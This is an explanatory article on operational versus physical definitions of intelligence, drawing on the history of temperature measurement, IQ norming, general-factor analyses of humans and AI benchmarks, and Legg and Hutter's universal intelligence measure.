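# Can intelligence be defined physically? Operational and physical definitions, and what "superhuman" means

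## What is the difference between an operational and a physical definition?

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists and computer scientists usually measure it by results. An IQ test compares a person's score on a set of questions with other people's scores. A benchmark counts how many of a set of problems an AI system solves. Neither method requires an account of what intelligence is, but both depend on choices about which questions to ask, how to mark the answers and, for IQ, which people to use for comparison.

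Physical quantities do not seem to depend on the choice of a test or a comparison group. A kettle of water, a star and a human body each have a mass and a temperature, which can be found without either. Some researchers want a definition of intelligence that applies as widely. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) argues that accounts based on behavioural benchmarks are not explicitly grounded in physical law, which makes it hard to compare very different systems in a principled way. In *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, Chattopadhyay (2026) proposes a single thermodynamic scale that would run from passive matter to language models and people. This also matters in practice, because people now often call AI systems "superhuman", and that claim requires a way to compare machines with humans.

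An operational definition specifies a concept by a procedure for measuring it, such as a test and its scoring rule. A physical definition specifies a concept in terms of physical quantities, applies to any system, and does not refer to a test or comparison group. Temperature has had both kinds of definition, and its history shows what is needed to move from an operational definition to a physical one.

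### Bridgman and the length of a street car

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, popularized the idea that a measuring procedure can define a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure them. Einstein's theory of relativity had also shaken him. Einstein had asked how anyone would find out whether two distant events happen at the same time, and found that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Earlier physicists had assumed that the events either are simultaneous or are not, without asking how to tell.

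Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded from this that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example is length, which on his view means only the procedure for measuring it. To find the length of a house lot, we lay a measuring rod along it, mark where the rod ends, move the rod up to the mark, and count how many times we do this. Even this simple procedure requires that the rod be at its standard temperature and not be a magnet.

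To measure a moving street car, we could jump aboard and use the rod as before, but only if the car is slow enough. For something as fast as a cathode particle (an electron), we need Einstein's procedure. Observers with synchronised clocks note where the object's two ends are at the same instant, then measure the distance between those two places. The length we measure on board is the same as when the car stands still, while the length from Einstein's procedure shrinks as the speed rises. For large pieces of land, surveyors measure one base line with a tape and work out the rest from angles, so they have to assume that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds. Bridgman concluded that these procedures define strictly different concepts, which ought to have different names. He allowed them to share the name "length" for convenience, provided that the procedures agree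 wherever we can apply both.

Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a history of operational definitions in psychology, reports an objection that L. J. Russell made in 1928. If a ruler and a surveyor's triangulation measure two unrelated concepts, then their agreement about the width of a field is as meaningless as a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across their chest both reading 37. Two rulers would also define two concepts, and so would one ruler on two different days. The philosopher Carl Hempel later objected that science would have endless concepts of length and temperature, when it aims for a simple and unified account of the world.

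Another objection, emphasised by the philosopher Donald Gillies, matters more for intelligence. If a procedure defines a concept, it cannot be a bad way of measuring that concept. So if intelligence is just the score on a certain test, as the psychologist Edwin Boring came close to saying in 1923, it makes no sense to ask whether the test measures intelligence well. Yet people do ask this, and they seem to understand the question.

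By 1938 Bridgman had conceded that his statement was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Psychologists, meanwhile, had adopted the phrase "operational definition" in a milder sense. A researcher studying anger may record blood pressure or loudness of voice as an indirect sign of it, but Green observes that most psychologists who do this still believe anger is more than the reading. The part of Bridgman's thinking that has held up best is his warning that a concept does not automatically keep its meaning outside the range where its procedure works. Anyone who gives a machine a test that psychologists calibrated on people is using a concept outside that range.

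### How temperature stopped depending on thermometers

For a long time temperature was whatever thermometers showed, and the first difficulty was getting consistent readings. Thermometers need fixed points, states of matter that always give the same reading. Boiling water proved less reliable as a fixed point than it seemed. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the subject in 1776, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where water boils. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. Experimenters eventually got a dependable fixed point by placing the thermometer in the steam instead of the water and by specifying the air pressure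 and the vessel. They did this through patient, careful work, without a settled theory of what heat is.

A harder problem was deciding which liquid measures temperature correctly. Suppose thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water are each marked 0 in freezing water and 100 at the boiling point, with even divisions between. They agree at those two points but nowhere else. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, course notes on a book of that title by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang. When the mercury thermometer reads 25, the water one reads 5. The correct liquid is the one that expands evenly as temperature rises, but we can't find out which liquid does that without already having a way to measure temperature, so the problem seems circular.

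De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by using a theory to calculate the true temperature. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees must give water at 50 degrees, and that other proportions give other known values. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, so mercury was much the closest. But he had assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. In 1808 the chemist John Dalton denied this, based on a rival theory of heat, and nobody could settle the dispute without a trustworthy thermometer.

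Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter who published his results in 1847, made more progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied their construction, rather than trying to show that any thermometer was true. A type that failed this test could hardly be giving true temperatures. Mercury thermometers failed it. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C and one of crystal glass read 360.5 °C. Air thermometers, which measure temperature through the pressure of enclosed air, agreed far better. When Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, their readings stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other up to 340 °C.

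This test needed almost no theory of heat, but it did assume that a real property has only one value in a given situation, which most people would find hard to give up. Consistency also cannot show that a thermometer is right. If several types had passed while disagreeing with each other, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them. This was a real danger, because a thermometer he filled with a sulphurous gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 °C near 320 °C.

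William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took up the problem the year after Regnault's results came out. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he praised the air thermometer but pointed out that its scale still depended on the behaviour of one particular substance. Strictly, he wrote, it was only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". To avoid this, he drew on Sadi Carnot, a French engineer who had studied how much work a heat engine can do. An engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and passes the rest to something cold. Carnot had argued that in a perfect engine the amount of work depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam, air or any other substance. Thomson used the work to define the temperatures. One degree, anywhere on his scale, is the drop in temperature through which a unit of heat yields a fixed amount of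 work.

That first scale had a degree of fixed meaning but no natural zero; in effect it ran downwards without end. It also rested on a mistaken belief, that an engine merely lets heat down from hot to cold, as a mill lets down water, and uses none of it up. After James Joule's experiments had shown that heat and work convert into each other, Thomson revised the definition. In the version of 1854, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine takes in at one of them to the heat that it gives out at the other:

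T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If the engine takes in 400 joules from the hot body, does 100 joules of work and passes 300 joules to the cold body, then the hot body's temperature is 4/3 that of the cold body. The formula doesn't depend on the properties of mercury, air or glass. It also defines zero as the cold body's temperature at which the engine would turn all the heat into work and pass none on. Only the size of the unit is left to choose, which is done by assigning a number to one reference state.

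Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson still had to connect the definition to a real instrument. He argued that a thermometer containing an ideal gas would show absolute temperature exactly. He and Joule then estimated how far real gases depart from the ideal by forcing them through a porous plug and measuring, with ordinary thermometers, how much they warmed or cooled. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to build the one that corrects it.

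So better instruments and more careful technique were enough for the fixed points, and very nearly enough for Regnault's choice of air. They could never have produced a scale independent of every substance, because every thermometer contains some substance. That took a theory relating temperature to heat and work in all materials, and fitting the theory to actual thermometers took instruments as well. De Luc also had a theory, but he failed because the thermometers of his day were not good enough to test it.

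### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Thomson's two definitions differ in how much we can infer from their numbers. The standard terms for this come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by Stanley Smith Stevens, a Harvard psychologist and one of the keenest promoters of operational definitions in psychology. He sorted scales by what we can do to their numbers without losing information.

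On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness ranks talc at 1, gypsum at 2, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, because each of these minerals scratches the ones below it. The difference in hardness between 9 and 10 need not equal the difference between 1 and 2. We could square every number, so that corundum had 81 and diamond 100, and the scale would work just as well because the order would be the same.

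On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences have meaning too. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and the steps remain equal in other units. In Fahrenheit the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86, so both steps are 18 degrees. But ratios of temperatures change with the units. Twenty is twice 10, while 68 is only 1.36 times 50, even though the temperatures are the same. The ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero, and the Celsius zero is the freezing point of water, not an absence of temperature.

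A ratio scale has a real zero, so ratios also have meaning. A 2-metre plank is twice as long as a 1-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres or feet. The Kelvin scale, the modern form of Thomson's second definition, is a ratio scale for temperature. 10 °C is 283.15 K and 20 °C is 293.15 K, a ratio of about 1.035, so a day at 20 °C is about 3.5 per cent hotter than a day at 10 °C. Thomson's 1848 scale had equal degrees but no natural zero, so it was an interval scale.

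These distinctions determine which claims about intelligence make sense. Saying that one system is more intelligent than another requires only an ordinal scale. Saying that the gap between two systems has doubled requires an interval scale, and saying that one system is twice as intelligent as another requires a ratio scale. Stevens classified intelligence tests as ordinal scales, or at best as scales with approximately equal intervals, and remarked that testers don't need to define zero intelligence. He added that, strictly, even an average assumes more than an ordinal scale provides, but he would not forbid averages because they often lead to useful results.

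### Four tests for a physical definition of intelligence

Temperature suggests what to ask of anyone who offers a physical definition of intelligence. The definition should pass four tests:

1. It uses physical quantities, such as energy, work and time. Thomson's definition uses heat and work.
2. It applies to any substrate, that is, to any material a system is made of, such as neurons or silicon. Carnot's result holds for steam and air alike.
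3. It has a zero and a unit, so that ratios have meaning.
4. It refers to no reference population, the people against whose results a tester compares a system's result. A star has its temperature whatever the temperature of other stars.

A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others. The share of benchmark problems that an AI system solves does not depend on a reference population, but a list of problems is not a physical quantity, and a system that scores zero may still have some ability. A measure in physical units can also depend on a benchmark. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes measures in bits per joule and describes the resulting numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal".

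A physical definition can pass all four and still define the wrong thing. Mass passes them, but mass isn't intelligence. The definition must also keep some connection with what people meant by the word before. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of kilns hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass, so he built a scale based on how much pieces of clay shrank. Converted to ordinary degrees, it put one of his furnaces at 21,877 °F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell used everyday experience to criticise some of Wedgwood's results. Any chemist who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red. Its melting point therefore could not be as far above red heat as Wedgwood's figures implied, which showed that the clay scale did not track temperature correctly.

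A similar worry motivates the conditions that *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) sets for a workable definition. The definition must not be tailored to humans, must respect physical limits such as finite energy and time, must be open to measurement and disproof, and must exclude things that create or maintain order without being intelligent, such as crystals, flames and hurricanes. These conditions do not include a zero or a unit, but they add selectivity to the four tests. Djordjevic meets the selectivity condition by counting order as intelligent only if it is useful for survival or some other goal, and grants that physics alone does not supply the goal. Temperature can be defined without a goal, because heat flows from hotter bodies to colder ones regardless of what anyone wants.

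### Operational, behavioural and physical definitions

Most definitions of intelligence describe what a system achieves, without referring to energy or a particular test. Djordjevic cites a well-known one by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. This is a behavioural definition because it depends only on achievement, whether or not anyone could measure it. An operational definition must also include a measurement procedure, so this one is not yet operational, although people often describe such definitions that way. Somebody still has to pick the environments, run the system in them and add up the results.

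An IQ test with its scoring rule is both operational and behavioural, but a definition can also be operational without being behavioural. Suppose someone defined intelligence as the weight of the brain. The definition would be operational because anyone with a pair of scales could measure it, but it would not be behavioural because it would not depend on anything the brain's owner can do. Although weight is a physical quantity with a zero and a unit, the definition would still fail as a physical definition of intelligence because it leaves out every system that has no brain.

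Operational and physical definitions are compatible. A physical quantity still needs operations to measure it, and no one has ever built the perfect engine in Thomson's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* treats the main philosophical views of measurement as consistent in principle, because they address different questions. Operationalists ask what gives a quantity term its meaning, and realists ask whether the quantity exists independently of us. After temperature was defined physically, physicists kept using thermometers but had a standard by which to correct them. A purely operational definition cannot provide such a standard, because it defines the quantity as whatever the instrument reads.

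The physical definition also came late, and people had measured temperature successfully without it. Thomson began the paper that proposed the absolute scale by saying that thermometry already had "as complete a practical solution of the problem as can be desired" but lacked a satisfactory theory.

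## Why has intelligence testing not produced a physical scale?

Early intelligence testers had practical instruments but no satisfactory theory, much as Thomson described for thermometry. Psychologists have tested intelligence since 1905, but an IQ score is still a rank among people.

### What Boring meant

During the First World War the US Army gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million recruits. Edwin Boring served as an examiner and then analysed the results for an official report, according to the biographical entry *Boring, Edwin Garrigues*. The finding that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen alarmed the public. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring replied that the alarm came from a confusion of words. The tests measured one capacity, which stops growing in adolescence, as height does. Adults keep gaining skill and knowledge, which "mental age"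 leaves out.

Boring proposed that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, and meant it to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He was giving researchers a place to start and did not claim that a test score covers everything people mean by intelligence. Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, calls this view "proto-operationism" because Boring published it four years before Bridgman's book.

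Boring, who had trained as an engineer, compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. In this analogy, a special ability, such as skill at arithmetic, is like a machine that the power drives. When people complained that timed tests were unfair to those who work slowly but accurately, Boring answered that a car with a weak engine also gets up the hill, only later. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, and he said they had taken longer to become competent.

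The comparison with engines does not give a physical definition of intelligence, because Boring had no unit for mental work. Engineers can compare any two engines because they measure work in joules, whether an engine lifts coal or pumps water. A test counts correct answers per hour, and nothing shows that an arithmetic answer and a vocabulary answer are equal amounts of work.

Other psychologists borrowed from the natural sciences too. Akbay's philosophical history of the field, *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, recounts that in 1926 Edward Thorndike tried to equate intelligence with the number of possible connections between neurons. David Wechsler, who created the most widely used IQ tests, described intelligence in 1941 as a kind of biological energy, but by 1958 he thought the comparison was only a metaphor.

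### How a tester makes an IQ score

IQ, short for intelligence quotient, was originally a quotient. In 1916, Lewis Terman of Stanford University adapted the French psychologist Alfred Binet's test for American children. He divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. The formula made little sense for adults, whose mental age stops rising. It also gave children who ranked the same among their peers different scores at different ages. A child who scored two standard deviations below average (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread) had an IQ of 76 at age six but 84 at age fourteen.

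Wechsler therefore dropped mental age and based the score on how far a person stands from the average of their own age group. In a modern test this takes three steps. The tester counts the correct answers, which gives the raw score. Next, the tester finds what share of a norm group, a large sample of people of the same age, scored lower. Finally, the tester finds the point on a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, that has the same share of the curve below it. By convention the curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so

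IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean.

Suppose a test has 60 questions and the norm group is 1,000 thirty-year-olds. Half of them score below 30, 84 per cent score below 36, and 97.7 per cent score below 39. On a normal curve, those shares correspond to 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations above the mean, so raw scores of 30, 36 and 39 become IQs of 100, 115 and 130. Going from 100 to 115 takes six more correct answers, but going from 115 to 130 takes only three. We can't tell from the test whether those two steps are equal amounts of intelligence.

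The score also depends on how the norm group performed. If half the norm group had scored below 36, a raw score of 36 would have earned 100 instead of 115. Raw scores have risen in many countries since the early twentieth century, by about three IQ points per decade, so a performance that was average on old norms is below average on new ones.

IQ scores are set by convention to have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 0 is therefore 6.67 standard deviations below the mean, where a normal curve would put about one person in 76 billion, and does not mean an absence of intelligence. If the mean were set to 500 and the standard deviation to 100, IQs of 140 and 70 would become 767 and 300, so the first would no longer be twice the second.

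IQ would at least have equal intervals if intelligence followed a normal curve. Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill admitted in 1937 that they did not know whether it did and were "having to assume the answer in advance". They had also selected questions of suitable difficulty for each age, and the psychologist Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1942 that different selections could produce many other distributions. The bell curve of IQ scores is therefore partly a result of how the testers chose their questions.

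A tester can give a machine the same 60 questions and report what share of the norm group it beat. Turning that into an IQ is harder to justify, because the norms are set by age group and a machine doesn't belong to one. The conversion also fails above the norm group's highest score. If nobody in the group scored above 55, machines that score 56 and 60 have both beaten everyone, and the norms can't be used to measure how far apart they are. Finally, a short test is informative about people because those who do well on it tend to do well on other mental tasks. Researchers have to test separately whether this also holds for machines.

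### The general factor

People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on tests of memory, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. This is the best-established finding in intelligence research. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904 and explained it by a single general ability, which he called g. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

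Factor analysis is the method for extracting such a factor from the correlations. In its simplest form, it treats each test score as the sum of two parts, one due to a common factor and one specific to that test. How strongly a test reflects the common factor is its loading, λ. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 is then the product of their loadings:

r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

If three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. An analyst works in the other direction, from the correlations to the loadings. Here 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is 0.8 squared, so the first loading must be 0.8. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance (how much people's scores differ) that goes with the factor. The shares here are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, and their average of about 50 per cent is typical of real tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer,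 2026) gives a range of 40 to 60 per cent for people, using the first principal component, which is closely related to the common factor.

The g from one set of tests also agrees closely with the g from another, with correlations above 0.95 in one study that Krakauer cites, so g is not an accident of one test. But a common factor can appear without a common cause. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests could produce one. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though this mind has no general ability. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other develop, as reading helps a child learn history. This would also produce positive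 correlations without a single cause.

The factor g appears only in the differences between people, which is a serious obstacle to a physical definition, because such a definition has to apply to a single system. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations and no g, however clever everyone was. Nobody could discover g by experimenting only on themselves, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did to discover basic facts about memory. Even Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, thought it a mistake to call g a psychological process.

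One study suggests that something like g may operate within a person. Schmiedek and colleagues tested 101 people on 100 occasions over six months and tracked small changes in each person's results. Gignac and Szodorai report that each person's scores on different tests rose and fell together, most clearly for two kinds of memory, though these correlations were weaker than those between people. The nine tests covered only memory and processing speed, which is too narrow a range to measure general intelligence well.

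### Were the tests improved in a circle?

Thermometry and intelligence testing both started without a theory, but Akbay argues that intelligence testing never got past that stage, and calls the result "degenerate bootstrapping". Binet checked his test against teachers' opinions of their pupils. Henry Goddard, who translated it into English, doubted it until he saw that its results matched his assistants' judgements. Terman and Merrill then checked their 1937 revision against the 1916 version. Wechsler objected that Binet had designed the test to replace teachers' judgements, so agreement with school progress could not prove the test right, but he later used the same kind of evidence.

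Testers also built some results into the tests. On Terman's first version, girls did slightly better than boys before age fourteen, and boys did slightly better after that. For the 1937 revision, Terman and Merrill removed questions that were "less 'fair'" to one sex. They may have had good reasons, but nobody could then use the test to find out whether the sexes differ on average.

Factor analysis derives its factors from test scores, and the factors depend on which tests the analyst includes, so it did not define intelligence independently of the tests. These factors then became a standard for judging new tests. When Alan Kaufman based a test on theories of how the brain processes information, critics complained that it failed to measure the abilities that factor analysts had derived from earlier tests.

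One defence of intelligence tests is that their scores predict other outcomes. Akbay argues that many of these outcomes are not independent of the tests, because school exams resemble IQ tests and getting a prestigious job depends heavily on schooling. Job performance is a more independent check, and he gives its correlation with test scores as about 0.2, which would account for only 4 per cent of the differences in performance between workers. However, Krakauer, citing earlier research, calls g a strong predictor of both job performance and health.

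Even the lower figure is some evidence that the reasoning is not completely circular, because the tests could have failed to predict job performance at all. But prediction, however good, does not supply a unit or a zero. Carnot's theory of heat engines provided the basis for a physical scale of temperature, and psychology does not yet have an equivalent theory.

Brain research might produce a physical scale. The Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory, which Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed in 2007, traces differences in g to a network of 14 brain areas, mostly towards the front and upper back. In 1988 Haier had scanned people's brains while they solved abstract puzzles and found less activity in those with higher scores. This result looked especially promising for a physical definition, because if intelligent brains do the same work with less energy, perhaps researchers could define intelligence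 as a kind of efficiency.

Later results were less consistent. Men who were good at mathematics showed more brain activity while solving mathematical problems, and women showed no clear relationship. On harder tasks, people with high IQs showed more activity in the networks that the task required. Several studies linked intelligence to a thicker cortex, the brain's outer layer, but a study that followed children over time found that those with higher IQs started with a thinner cortex. People with the same IQ can also differ in brain size, cortical thickness and patterns of activity, so no single brain measurement can replace the IQ score.

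Even if the correlation were stronger, IQ would remain the standard, because researchers select brain measurements for their agreement with it. Jensen's proposal to measure intelligence by reaction time comes closer to a physical scale, since reaction time has a physical unit and a true zero. But speed alone does not show intelligence; a thermostat also reacts quickly. Someone must first choose which reactions count, and if they choose those that correlate with IQ, the definition of intelligence again depends on the IQ test. Measurements of brain tissue also cannot be applied to a computer. Akbay expects more progress if researchers study how people learn and solve problems instead of looking for the location of g.

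### Do AI models have a general factor?

Many leaderboards treat each benchmark as measuring a separate ability, an assumption that *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as naive. Researchers have tested this assumption by treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The newest large analysis, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard with 421 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, far higher than between tests given to people, and the usual statistical criteria supported only one factor.

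Other analyses mostly agree. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a single factor in tests of creativity, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one in standard benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes three older studies, by Ilić and Gignac, Ruan and colleagues, and Burnell and colleagues.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance that the first factor or component explains |
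|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, August 2026 | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench*, July 2026 | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer, April 2026 | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, March 2026 | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 tests | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 7 benchmarks | about 80% |
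| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 tasks | 33% of the variance that tasks share, for the largest of three factors |

Most of these figures are well above the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people, but that does not make AI models more "generally intelligent" than people. If testers gave the same tests to children of every age from three to eighteen, the scores would correlate very strongly, because older children do better at nearly everything. Testers avoid this by comparing children only with others of the same age.

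An AI model's release date is something like its age. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the sample was too small to rule out no fall. When Krakauer made a similar adjustment, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

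Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between tasks. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks and found a main factor that explained 72 per cent of their shared variance. Nearly half the variation in that factor was associated with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Designers choose this number, and human populations have no equivalent. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

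A substantial common factor remains after these corrections, but it could have several sources, including overlap in the internet text used to train the models and developers' efforts to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. The factor may also be changing. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models designed for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The second figure comes from just four models, so it is weak evidence of a change.

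We therefore can't equate this AI factor with human g. Both summarise correlations within a population, but the populations, the tests and the likely reasons for the correlations differ. The AI factor also doesn't provide a common scale. Krakauer converted it to a score from 0 for the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the strongest, o1-preview. Adding a weaker or stronger model would change the existing scores, much as a new norm group changes IQs.

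### One definition for people and machines

Gignac and Szodorai try to bring the two fields together with matching definitions for people and machines. They define human intelligence abstractly as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perception and thought. For artificial intelligence, they replace the person with an artificial system, and perception and thought with computational algorithms. The operational version of each definition replaces the novel goal with a "novel standardized task with veridical scoring". Standardised means everyone takes the test under the same procedure, and veridical scoring means experts agree on which answers are correct.

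Gignac and Szodorai insist that the goals used to measure intelligence be new, because practice can raise a score without raising intelligence. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. One student reached 106 after some 600 hours of practice, but other research found that practice with digits does not even help people remember letters. Gignac and Szodorai would call the student's gain expertise, which they distinguish from intelligence. In 2024 they judged that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but much less evidence of intelligence, because developers often trained them on material similar to the tests. They criticise Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, because it does not require the goals to be new.

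These definitions are useful because they let testers give people and machines the same test for the same stated reason, but they do not supply a unit or a zero. It is also hard to check whether a task is new to a machine, because the tester needs to know what was in its training data. Publishing a standardised test makes this harder, because its questions can end up in the next model's training data.

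## Can mathematics define intelligence for every possible agent?

Anyone who writes an intelligence test must choose which questions to ask. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid this choice by counting every task that a computer could set. They also wanted to avoid norm groups, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others and the whole field changes as technology advances.

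They turned each part of their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into mathematics. Researchers still rely on the result. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as inspiration for a continuous scale that runs through artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but doesn't set a precise score at which either begins. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this kind of definition among those closest to a consensus.

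### From goals to a formula

An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. Its environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so the task could be anything from winning at chess to finding food. Legg and Hutter used rewards because a machine may not understand spoken instructions, which is the same reason animal trainers use treats.

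In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. If the coins are fair, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always guesses "one" can expect a total of 0.5, and an agent that always guesses "two" can expect 0.25. This expected total reward is the agent's value in that environment, written V. If the coins were biased, a good agent would learn this from the results and change its guess.

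The rewards shrink in this version because Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Without that limit, they would have had to decide how much early rewards count against later ones. If one agent earns 0.9 in every round and another spends 80 rounds exploring and then earns 1.0 in every round, the first is far ahead after 100 rounds but behind after 1,000. With the limit, each environment determines this trade-off.

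The next step is to combine the values from all environments into one score. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, testers mark 10 as correct because adding 2 each time is a simpler rule than another formula that fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth.

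To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K. It is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print it, while a long random string has a large K. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment of length K has a weight of 2 to the power of minus K. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum, over every environment μ, of weight times value:

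Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it had a high value in one fairly complicated environment and low values almost everywhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it could learn a little in nearly every environment.

Nobody can compute this score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. To find the shortest program for something, we would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those run forever and no general method identifies which. A long search may keep finding shorter programs without showing how close they are to the shortest.

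Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. In the same way, a tester could estimate an agent's universal intelligence by trying it in a sample of environments, and improve the sample without changing the definition. This avoids the problem with Boring's definition, under which an intelligence test can't be wrong.

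### How a change of language reverses a ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K on a reference machine, a general-purpose computer with its own programming language, and someone has to choose that machine.

A simple example has two agents and only two environments, a maze and a card game. On the first reference machine, the shortest description of the maze has 3 bits and that of the card game has 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The second machine has a built-in command for dealing cards but none for drawing walls, so the maze takes 5 bits and the card game takes 3.

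| | Value in the maze | Value in the card game | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.038 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.125 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.8/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.103 and B scores 0.4/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.078, so A is more intelligent. On the second machine, B's score is more than three times A's, even though neither agent's performance in either environment has changed.

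Changing the machine can greatly change an environment's weight in the score, even though a standard theorem limits the change in K. Any general-purpose machine can run another machine's programs using a translator program, so changing machines alters K by at most the length of the translator. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for a description of a billion bits, but the score uses 2 to the power of minus K, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. The environments with the shortest descriptions carry most of the weight, and 100 bits matters most for them.

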